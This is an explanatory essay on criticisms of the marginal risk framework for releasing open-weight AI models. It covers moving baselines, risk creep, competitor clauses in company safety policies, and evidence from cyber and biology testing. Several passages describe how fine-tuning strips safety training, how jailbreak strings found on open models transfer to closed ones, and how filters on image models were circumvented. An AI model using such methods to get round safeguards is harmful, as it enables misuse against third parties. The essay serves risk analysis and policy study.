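# Conceptual criticisms of the marginal risk framework for open-weight AI models

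## What is the marginal risk framework, and what does it leave out?

The marginal risk framework is a method for judging how much danger comes from releasing an AI model for anyone to download. People who apply it estimate how much harm the release would add beyond what people can already cause with closed AI models, web search and ordinary software. Twenty-five researchers, led by Sayash Kapoor at Princeton and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford, set out the method in February 2024. Government agencies, scientific panels and AI developers have since adopted it, but critics argue that even a careful user could approve releases that turn out to be dangerous.

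### Open weights

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model through a website or from their own programs. The developer can then monitor the traffic, filter it and cut off anyone who abuses the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model from scratch, and it can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

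The leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute cited in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Hedlin also says that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

The framework paper's term is "open foundation model", a foundation model being a large general-purpose model on which others build products. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that set such models apart:

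- Access is broader. Developers can attach conditions, but these are hard to enforce. Meta offered its LLaMA weights in March 2023 to researchers who accepted a non-commercial license, and the weights soon leaked.
- Users can customize the model much more deeply, which includes undoing its safety training.
- Users can adapt and run the model locally. A hospital or a bank need not send confidential data to anybody.
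- The developer cannot take the model back. Websites can stop offering the weights, but existing copies remain and their owners can pass them on.
- The developer cannot monitor or moderate what people do with the model, because by default it never sees their requests. (Companies that host open models for others sometimes can.)

The paper attributes the benefits of openness, such as more competition and research that nobody could do through a company's interface, to these same properties. So the properties alone do not show whether a given release is a good idea.

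### The dispute over evidence

In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Department of Commerce agency, to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The same month, researchers at MIT published a study of what a malicious user could learn from an open language model about making a pandemic pathogen. They concluded that preventing the spread of model weights appeared necessary to avert mass harm.

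Kapoor and Bommasani's group saw this as a cautionary tale. Their companion article, Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), explains that the MIT team had not compared what the model supplied with what anyone could find on the internet. RAND and OpenAI then ran studies that made the comparison. Neither found that participants with a language model did significantly better than participants who had only the internet. These results don't show that the models made no difference, and they concern the chatbots of 2023, but they weakened the inference that a model makes an attack more likely because it can supply the relevant information.

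Kapoor and colleagues came to think that much of the disagreement arose because researchers had studied different parts of the problem. They scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in all but the one on child sexual abuse material. A study of spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient) described the attackers clearly but did not examine whether their messages would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. A study of disinformation estimated how cheaply a model could write propaganda but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues expect to be larger.

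They add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. By itself, though, it cannot show whether open models have increased the risk. In policy arguments, people can easily take "nobody has demonstrated marginal risk" to mean "the marginal risk is small".

### Marginal risk, absolute risk and the baseline

Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the baseline

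The baseline is the situation the analyst compares the release with. Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources. Suppose fraudsters in some country would succeed 100 times a year without any language models, 110 times with only closed models, and 112 times once an open model is released as well. The absolute risk after the release is 112 frauds a year. The marginal risk is 12 frauds a year compared with a world without language models, and 2 compared with a world with only closed ones. Both figures are correct, so readers can learn very little from a marginal risk figure without knowing its baseline.

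Marginal risk can be large. If the open model had raised the total to 300, its marginal risk against closed models would be 190. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including hypothetical ones such as releasing the same model as a service. They warn against assuming that the closed alternative is safe, since people also get around the safeguards on closed models.

### The six steps, applied to intimate images

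The method comes from threat modeling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one misuse vector (a specific way of doing harm) at a time and goes through six steps. The paper works through two cases. One is automated searching for software flaws, where it rates the marginal risk as low. The other is digitally altered intimate imagery, in which pictures of a real person are made sexual without that person's consent.

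The analyst first identifies the threat, meaning who would do what and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate analyses. For intimate imagery, the perpetrators are typically individuals, or groups that gather on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and they target people they know as well as public figures.

The second step is to assess the risk that exists without open models, which in this case was substantial. People had made such pictures with Photoshop for years, face-swapping programs had made the work easier, and one Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Some perpetrators used the pictures for extortion.

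Step three covers existing defenses. These matter a great deal for phishing, because a spam filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it. Defenses against intimate imagery are limited. The software that generates it runs on consumer devices and has spread widely, and the authors doubt that efforts within open-source communities to discourage this use will be enough. Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across them.

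The analyst turns to the evidence of marginal risk only at the fourth step. An open model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds no marginal risk. Open image models added a lot, because users can fine-tune them to produce sexual images of a particular person, and a non-expert can use a shared fine-tuned version far more easily than Photoshop. A closed developer can enforce restrictions on such requests, but users of Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights Stability AI published in August 2022, easily circumvented its filters. By early 2024 there were several documented incidents with identifiable victims. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a later review of the evidence by a panel of experts, supports the finding. It cites several studies in which the open release of image models led to a significant increase in sexual images of particular people and in child sexual abuse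 material.

The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, by strengthening old defenses or building new ones. Many image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so Kapoor and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to stop them from spreading. But they think authorities and platforms can and should crack down on models tailored for this purpose and on the distribution of the images. They are unsure how much new laws would achieve, because perpetrators can use anonymous or encrypted channels.

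Last, the analyst lists the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or attackers will adapt. For intimate imagery, the main entry is that people will keep misusing the models they already have, even if future models have robust safeguards.

The framework paper concluded that open models "pose considerable marginal risk at present" and that plausible defenses seem hard, so the framework does not automatically favor release. What to do about such a finding is less clear. The paper did not call for limits on releasing image models. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), which shares several of its authors, had already argued that licensing rules aimed at the most expensive models would miss the problem, since image generators take vastly fewer resources to train. The finding also depends on the baseline. Open image models look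 risky compared with Photoshop or with closed models that have working filters, but one more model of the same quality would add much less risk compared with the image models already on people's laptops.

### The limits the authors set

Kapoor and colleagues say the framework is not a complete rule for release decisions, because it has no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits and does not count what is lost by not releasing a model. An analyst could therefore complete all six steps correctly and still not know whether to publish the weights.

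The framework also covers only known risks. The analysis starts from a named threat, so it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of, which the authors call "unknown unknowns". They also consider only intentional misuse, and a footnote excludes scenarios in which AI systems take over.

The remaining limit is that the analysis can show where coordination is needed but does nothing to bring it about. To reduce the harm from intimate imagery, model developers would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where users share customized image models. The authors expected that all these gaps would require other approaches alongside theirs.

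### Uptake

The NTIA based its July 2024 report on marginal risk. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed weights, greater than the risk from other technologies and lesser AI models, and greater than the risk from weights already released. The agency added that releasing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. In the fact sheet published with the report, NTIA (2024) concluded that the government should monitor open models but not mandate restrictions on them.

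NTIA also reported that public commenters generally agreed with a marginal analysis, and it quoted more than a dozen of them. The agreement was not entirely independent, because employees of three supportive commenters, GitHub, Meta and the Center for Democracy & Technology, had co-written the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had no employees among the co-authors, also endorsed comparing open models with existing technology.

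In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right measure for greater openness. It added the condition that companies or regulators first settle on a stable level of tolerable risk. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is less supportive. It calls assessing marginal risk "one approach", describes it as complex in practice, and warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

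The concept has spread well beyond open release. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts first estimate the risk of, for example, a cyberattack without language models, then calculate how much the models add. Many organizations now rely on marginal risk in their safety policies, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), but they disagree about the baseline. Some compare a new model with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model, and some with a competitor's. The same term therefore covers quantities that can differ as much as the 12 and the 2 in the fraud example.

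The Chinese company Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models, is one of the latest adopters of the marginal risk framework. Its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written with the safety organization Concordia AI, uses a comparison with closed models to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. A model that exceeds the best closed ones calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them gets lighter treatment. Z.AI's framework also uses a second technique, worst-case analysis, in which testers tamper with the model themselves to find out what a capable attacker could extract from it.

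Three objections go further than the limits the authors acknowledged:

1. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so total risk can grow very large through steps that all look acceptable.
2. Tests of present models say little about the marginal risk of stronger ones.
3. Nobody can undo the release of weights, so developers should take precautions before anyone has shown harm.

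## Can risk rise unnoticed when each release becomes the baseline for the next?

A rule that allows only small increases in risk can still let total risk rise a lot if each approved model becomes part of the baseline for the next. This can happen even when everyone applies the rule correctly, and it can go unnoticed unless someone also tracks the total.

### The arithmetic of small steps

Write R₀ for the risk before a series of releases and Rₙ for the risk after the nth. A moving baseline includes all earlier releases, so it captures only the latest step. A fixed baseline stays at R₀ and captures the whole rise:

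moving baseline: Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁

fixed baseline: Rₙ − R₀

The total rise in risk from a fixed baseline is the sum of the rises measured from each release to the next. If a rule caps each of those rises at c, the total after n releases can reach n × c, which has no limit as long as developers keep releasing models.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack starts at 1% a year, and ten releases each add half a percentage point. A regulator rejects any release that raises the risk by more than one point.

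| Release | Risk per year | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 6% | 0.5 points | 5 points |

All ten releases pass if each one becomes the baseline for the next, and the risk reaches 6%. If the baseline is fixed, the third release fails and the risk stays at 2%.

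Developers can also get around a moving baseline by taking smaller steps. A model that adds three points of risk at once would fail the test, but six successive versions that add half a point each would pass and raise risk by the same total. A cap on the increase per year would stop a single developer from doing this, but ten developers who are each allowed one point a year could still add ten points a year between them.

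In practice, nobody can measure such risks to half a point, and risk can also fall. Email providers improve their filters and software companies fix flaws, which is why the framework's fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend itself. If better defenses took off half a point after each release, risk would be no higher after ten releases than before the first. So the arithmetic shows that a cap on each step won't stop risk from climbing, but it doesn't prove that risk will climb.

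Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, apply this reasoning to AI developers. Their "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. Their "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied. They warned that a shift toward post-AI baselines could make each model appear to add little risk while the cumulative risk became unacceptable. They recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about risk factors, and be ready to reduce cumulative risk by the time it gets too high.

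The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls this problem "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum adds that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) used the image of a ratchet earlier, in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, but for a different problem. By "access ratchet" they meant that once a technique is easy to use and has proved worthwhile for malicious people, it is much harder to deal with, because access generally can't be undone. They also described a "slow drip problem", in which research advances so gradually that nobody can say where the dangerous part begins. This is closer to the present objection, but they raised it as a difficulty for people who want to limit access, not as a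 criticism of comparing each release with the last.

The access ratchet still keeps an open-weight model in the baseline permanently, whereas a closed developer that weakened its safeguards can bring the baseline back down by strengthening them again.

### Two developers who cite each other

A different problem arises when two models are substitutes. Suppose the risk is 1% a year if neither model is released, and 3% if one or both are. Each developer expects the other to publish and reasons that its own release will therefore change nothing. Both publish, and the risk rises by two percentage points, even though each developer correctly calculated a marginal risk of zero given the other's release.

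This is harder to detect than risk creep. In the earlier example, an outsider could add up the ten reported increases and get the right total of five points, but here the reported increases add up to zero.

Marginal risk can be small even when total risk is large, because ten developers don't necessarily each add a tenth of the total. Suppose each model has an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster, and one disaster is as bad as several. The first model brings the risk to 50%, the second adds 25 points, and the third adds only 12.5, for a total of 87.5%. If the models share the same flaws, later ones add even less. A low marginal risk can therefore result from a very dangerous baseline.

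Courts have faced a similar problem. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who works in five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without that mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all the owners liable.

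### What the companies' policies allowed

Williams and colleagues work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. They looked at the safety policies in which AI companies set out what dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they would then require. By October 2025 thirteen organizations had published one. At least six of the thirteen referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models:

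| Company | Provision as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its required safeguards if another developer passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. |
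| Google DeepMind | May adjust the recommended security for a model if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities. |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a given threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | Considers the uplift a model gives beyond available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | Asks whether a model gives material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

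Two of these provisions raise a problem close to mutual citation. Anthropic's applies even if a competitor is only "on track" to pass the threshold, so a company could act on a release that hasn't happened yet. Meta's test, taken literally, could clear two equivalent models at once, because if either were withheld, the attack would still be possible with the other. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

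OpenAI has promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and the Frontier Model Forum notes a similar commitment from Anthropic. Two companies bound by such promises can't take turns undercutting each other, but both could lower their safeguards to just above the level of a third company's that has made no such promise.

Most of these clauses concern the safeguards and security of closed models, but they matter to the debate about open weights because one company's open release can become another's reason for weaker protection. Microsoft's policy explicitly mentions open-weight models. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also appears to let companies use open models as a baseline for security measures, though it is less clear whether the code allows this for other safety measures.

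The clauses were fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government; it adopted the broader version in October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause in their first policies and added one in 2025. Google DeepMind later moved the other way on one point, deleting a sentence that made its adoption of the protocols depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. The wording may have changed again since then, as Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites documents on capability thresholds that Anthropic and Meta published in 2026.

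A single company can also use both kinds of baseline. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed the risk of a model without safeguards. Anthropic's clause about competitors applied later, when the company decided which safeguards to require.

### When a substitute really makes no difference

The companies' reasoning is sound in one situation. If a terrorist can already get equally good help from another model, stricter safeguards on yours may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, and then ask what would have to be true for the total risk of misuse to stay level. They give three conditions, assuming that the two models are equally capable:

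- Malicious users know that the riskier model exists. This is questionable, since information about its dangerous abilities may not be public, and some people will simply use the model they have heard of.
- They can switch to it easily. Switching costs are probably low in most cases, but a model may need expensive hardware or be difficult to set up. Moving from a closed model to an open one could be relatively costly.
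- Having both models gives them no advantage over having one. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

These conditions apply to open releases too. A second open-weight model with the same test scores could still add risk if it runs on cheaper hardware, comes with better instructions or is better known. An analyst who compares only the scores would miss these differences.

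For accidents the case is weaker still. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm depends on how many people use it, so a second careless chatbot with its own users adds to the total even if it is no worse than the first. (The framework itself covers only intentional misuse.)

Companies would also have to check the facts about their competitors, which Williams and colleagues think is very hard. Developers keep some of their safeguards secret, and even testing one's own model is difficult. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had established whether the model needed them. This part of the criticism is weaker when the competitor's model is open, because anyone can download and test it, as OpenAI did before its own open release in 2025.

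### The gpt-oss release

OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss language models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises. The company assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

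They compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 at hacking. Every model scored zero without hints on the hardest exercises, which simulate an attack on a whole network.

Results were closer in biology, where the modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, but often only by a little. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and was slightly better than DeepSeek's model at finding errors in experimental protocols. On a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, it was significantly better than all three of the other open models. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser, and about the same as o3.

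Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk" compared with existing open models, but acknowledged that it might add a small amount of new biological capability. They had not put the competing models through the same malicious fine-tuning, so the real gap may have been smaller than the measured one. But some of the margins of error were several points wide.

Those margins matter for risk creep because a regulator can't enforce a cap smaller than the increase a test can detect. In theory, a cap of zero would avoid the problem. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport regulation principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If every release met that standard, total risk could never rise, however often the baseline moved. But if a test can't detect a gain of three points, the cap is about three points in practice,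 even if the policy sets it at zero.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warn that a series of open releases could gradually push capabilities to a high or critical level without any clear jump, and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They partly did this for gpt-oss by comparing it with o3 as well as with other open models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The release therefore didn't rest only on a baseline that shifts with each new open model.

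The release of gpt-oss moved the baseline for the next developer. If three more releases each gained as much on SecureBio's tests as gpt-oss had over DeepSeek's model, the best open model would be 12 to 20 points ahead of that DeepSeek model, and each developer could describe its own step as small. This sequence is hypothetical, and scores are not the same as risk. But open models did keep improving. Zhang reports that in December 2025 DeepSeek released one that scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests. Anyone repeating OpenAI's comparison after that would have started from a stronger baseline.

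### Does the framework require a moving baseline?

It doesn't. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines, so an analyst could choose the world of 2023.

Their wording also gives some protection against risk creep among open models. The second and third steps cover the risks and defenses that exist "absent open foundation models", and the marginal risk is what open models in general add. Read literally, this baseline excludes last year's open model. NTIA later required a risk to be greater than the risk from weights already released, and OpenAI also used other open models as a comparison.

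The protection is incomplete, however, because closed models do belong in the baseline and they keep getting better. The fourth step also starts from "the status quo", which could easily include earlier open releases. Kapoor and colleagues don't say when an analyst should prefer a fixed baseline to a moving one, so a developer can pick whichever makes its model look safer.

The framework paper came out more than a year before Alaga and Chen's paper and the GovAI brief, so it contains no direct answer to them. Its list of limitations does not include the accumulation of small increases in risk. The closest item is that developers may face coordination problems in deciding when to release models.

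The critics don't want to abandon marginal risk. Williams and colleagues call it a sensible approach in general but object to using competitors as the baseline. They also point out that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely they are. The same lack of evidence makes it hard to catch a gradual rise by tracking absolute risk.

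A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The regulator with the one-point limit might face a risk that developers outside its reach have already raised from 1% to 4%. If a careful company then wants to publish a model that would add no risk, the regulator refuses because the total is three points above the fixed baseline. The public loses the model's benefits, and the risk stays at 4%. The Frontier Model Forum similarly objects that a static standard could handicap developers whose competitors are less strict, and that these developers may be unable to maintain it without shared rules. A static standard also ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI.

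It is better to calculate both marginal and total risk and use them for different decisions. The marginal figure is right for estimating what a single release would change, while the total should guide decisions about whether developers and governments need to act together, for instance by agreeing on common limits or paying for better defenses.

Z.AI's framework partly addresses this. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities means the release threshold should change, and to suspend any release that crosses certain absolute "red lines". But they also base the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. As those improve, a model of the same ability will move from the most intensive testing into a lighter category, even if it is just as dangerous as before.

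The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information for others to do the same. That would discourage developers from falling below the baseline, but the baseline could still move. Someone would have to monitor the total risk, and Williams and colleagues think it is especially plausible that risk will build up gradually while no regulator or other body does so.

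## Do tests of today's models say anything about stronger ones?

Most evidence about marginal risk comes from models that people can already test, and it can go out of date quickly. A study of a 2023 chatbot may be right about that chatbot and still be a poor guide to models released in 2027.

The best-known case for planning around future models is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published in September 2023, five months before the framework paper. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, but argued that some models arriving in the near future might be too dangerous to publish.

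### Why openness might come to favor attackers

Seger and colleagues define highly capable models as foundation models that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. They avoid the term "frontier model" because the frontier moves, and a model that has fallen behind it can still do serious damage. The extreme risks they have in mind are significant physical harm and disruption to key functions of society, for example through biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. They thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of that level.

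Supporters of openness reply that publication also helps defenders, because more people can look for flaws and fix them. To weigh the two effects, Seger and colleagues use five factors from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, which amount to these questions:

- Would attackers or defenders have obtained the knowledge anyway? If so, publication changes less.
- Can they understand it and put it to use?
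- How many more people will work on defenses once it is public?
- Do effective fixes exist?
- How hard is it to get the fixes to everyone who needs them?

For ordinary software, the answers usually favor defenders. Attackers could probably have found the flaw themselves, a patch normally removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch.

Seger and colleagues expect releasing model weights to become riskier as AI models become more capable. Access to the weights gives attackers knowledge they could not easily have gained otherwise. For example, researchers used open models to generate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Fixes are slow and partial because even developers don't understand well how their models work. Users may not want the fixes either. A software update usually protects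 the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes a capability, which gives anyone who liked that capability a reason to keep the old version.

They call this conclusion tentative because the balance will differ between models and uses. The conclusion is most convincing for flaws in the model itself, such as ways around its safety training, and less convincing for attacks on third parties. If a criminal uses an open model to write malware, a hospital can protect its own computers even if nobody has fixed the model.

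### Assuming the worst without predicting it

Seger and colleagues' general advice is that it is "prudent to assume" the next generation of models could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real. They give three reasons: AI is advancing fast, verifying that a system is safe is immensely difficult, and society struggles to prevent harm even from existing systems. They add that developers have often discovered what a model could do only after deploying it.

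In a footnote, however, they say that they do not claim existing models are already too risky, and that they make no predictions about how risky the next generation will be. This is compatible with their assumption, just as engineers can design bridges for floods that they don't expect next year. The assumption also requires fairly little of developers. They would have to assess the risks and be willing to keep a model closed if the risks outweigh the benefits, and a small chance of catastrophe could justify that.

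Other parts of the paper do go further than the footnote. The first of its five recommendations contains a prediction, although one without a date:

1. Developers and governments should accept that publishing certain very capable models would be too dangerous, at least at first. Some may become safe to publish later, as defenses improve.
2. Developers should base the decision on a rigorous risk assessment, which must cover what people could do by modifying the model. Testers therefore need to be able to fine-tune it before release.
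3. Developers should consider alternatives that offer some of the same benefits, such as releasing a model in stages or giving access to selected researchers and auditors.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together which components of a model (weights, training code, data) are safe to release in which combinations.
5. Governments should oversee open models and, where the stakes are high enough, enforce safety measures through liability, licensing or fines.

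The missing date is a weakness because, if a particular model turns out to be harmless, anyone who holds this view can say that the dangerous one is still to come. Seger and colleagues don't specify a test result from which a developer could tell that the time had arrived.

### How the framework's authors scored the paper

Kapoor and colleagues included the paper among the seven studies they scored, but assessed only its treatment of cybersecurity. They gave it no better than partial credit on any of the framework's six steps:

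| Step | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Partial | Malware described in very broad terms, with no particular attackers named |
| Existing risk | None | Nothing on how common or harmful malware attacks already are |
| Existing defenses | Partial | Examples such as bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), but no detail on how well they work |
| Evidence of marginal risk | None | No evidence that open models had contributed to attacks, and no comparison with the internet or closed models |
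| Ease of defense | Partial | Some discussion of bug bounties and staged release, but not of language models as defensive tools |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | None | Balance between attack and defense called tentative, but not analyzed for cybersecurity |

Much of this is fair. In 2023 anyone could have looked up how common malware attacks were and said which attackers they were worried about. A forecast about future models needs that information as much as a study of present ones does. It is less fair to demand evidence that open models had already contributed to attacks, because nobody can produce incidents caused by a model that doesn't exist yet. Kapoor and colleagues' own caveat, that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, applies here.

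The scoring also isn't a rebuttal, because Kapoor and colleagues' low rating was for automated searches for software flaws, and they say that creating malware needs a separate analysis.

### Two questions and one real disagreement

The two papers mostly answer different questions, so it is possible to accept both answers. Kapoor and colleagues asked what existing studies had shown about the risk from open models, and found the evidence weak for several kinds of misuse. Seger and colleagues asked how developers should prepare for models that nobody had built. Each group also accepts part of the other's argument. Seger and colleagues say openness has been beneficial so far, and Kapoor and colleagues say more capable models are likely to bring greater potential for misuse.

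Seger and colleagues want developers and policymakers to put measures in place now, while the evidence is still missing. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund research first, and to consider further intervention once the uncertainty has fallen, if the marginal risk proves significant. But if models improve faster than researchers can study them, a model that poses a significant marginal risk may be released before the uncertainty has fallen.

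The group that proposed the framework has given three replies. Kapoor gave one after a reader objected that policymakers should consider what attackers could do with future systems, not only the past. Kapoor agreed that people should assess the risk proactively and said this was why the group had proposed a framework.

The paper itself contains the other two. An analyst can apply the framework again as models improve. The sixth step, which covers uncertainties and assumptions, can also include forecasts of how capabilities will grow or how cheap models will become to run. Kapoor and colleagues note that such forecasts would affect estimates of how well misuse would work and on what scale.

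These replies show that the framework isn't limited to old models, but they don't settle how much weight a forecast should carry. The framework has no rule for combining evidence of low risk today (step four) with a forecast of high risk in a year (step six), so an analyst could honestly report either as the main finding. Repeating the analysis works only if someone does it before each release, because developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

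### Cybersecurity since 2024

The cybersecurity case is a good test because Kapoor and colleagues wrote down what their low rating depended on. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Attackers and defenders had long used other automated tools to find them. A closed developer would also struggle to tell a criminal's request from a security engineer's, which narrows the gap between open and closed models. The rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved.

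Capabilities have grown quickly. The security group Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete, counted in the time a human would need. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, or grown about eighteenfold in two years. The best models of early 2026 completed tasks of roughly three hours, and one reached 10.5 hours when the researchers let it process five times as much text.

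The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests in which a model attacks a simulated network on its own. In one, "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can usually remove its safeguards.

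Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organization.

All of these results concern closed models or AI in general, but there is also one for open weights. When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, they publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running summary by a research institute, reports an October 2026 experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Seger and colleagues had contrasted AI with ordinary software, where they counted easy patching as an advantage for defenders. The experiment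 weakens that contrast because it shows that attackers with a good enough model can use a patch to find and exploit the flaw while users are still waiting for the update.

None of this proves that attackers now have the advantage. Researchers, not criminals, carried out the Firefox attacks, and AISI said in July 2026 that its simulated networks lacked the active defenders a well-protected company would have. Defenders also have better tools. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into its model-sharing platform in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang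 can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned toward thinking that AI may favor offense, at least in the short term.

The assumption that defenders would have better access to the best tools has partly held, but only because some developers chose to restrict access to their best models. Zhang notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of cybersecurity concerns. An open release would give attackers and defenders the same model at the same time.

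So the low rating from 2024 may well have been right at the time, but nobody should still rely on it. Kapoor and colleagues' method deserves some credit, because later readers can use the listed assumptions to judge when to redo the analysis, but only if they remember those assumptions along with the rating.

### Biology since 2024

In biology, the direct evidence of uplift is still weak. The early RAND and OpenAI studies found that chatbots gave no significant advantage over the internet. Kapoor and colleagues also doubted that information was the main obstacle, and thought stronger defenses might come later in the process. They cited controls on buying raw materials as one defense that earlier risk studies had overlooked.

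*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of practical work by 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

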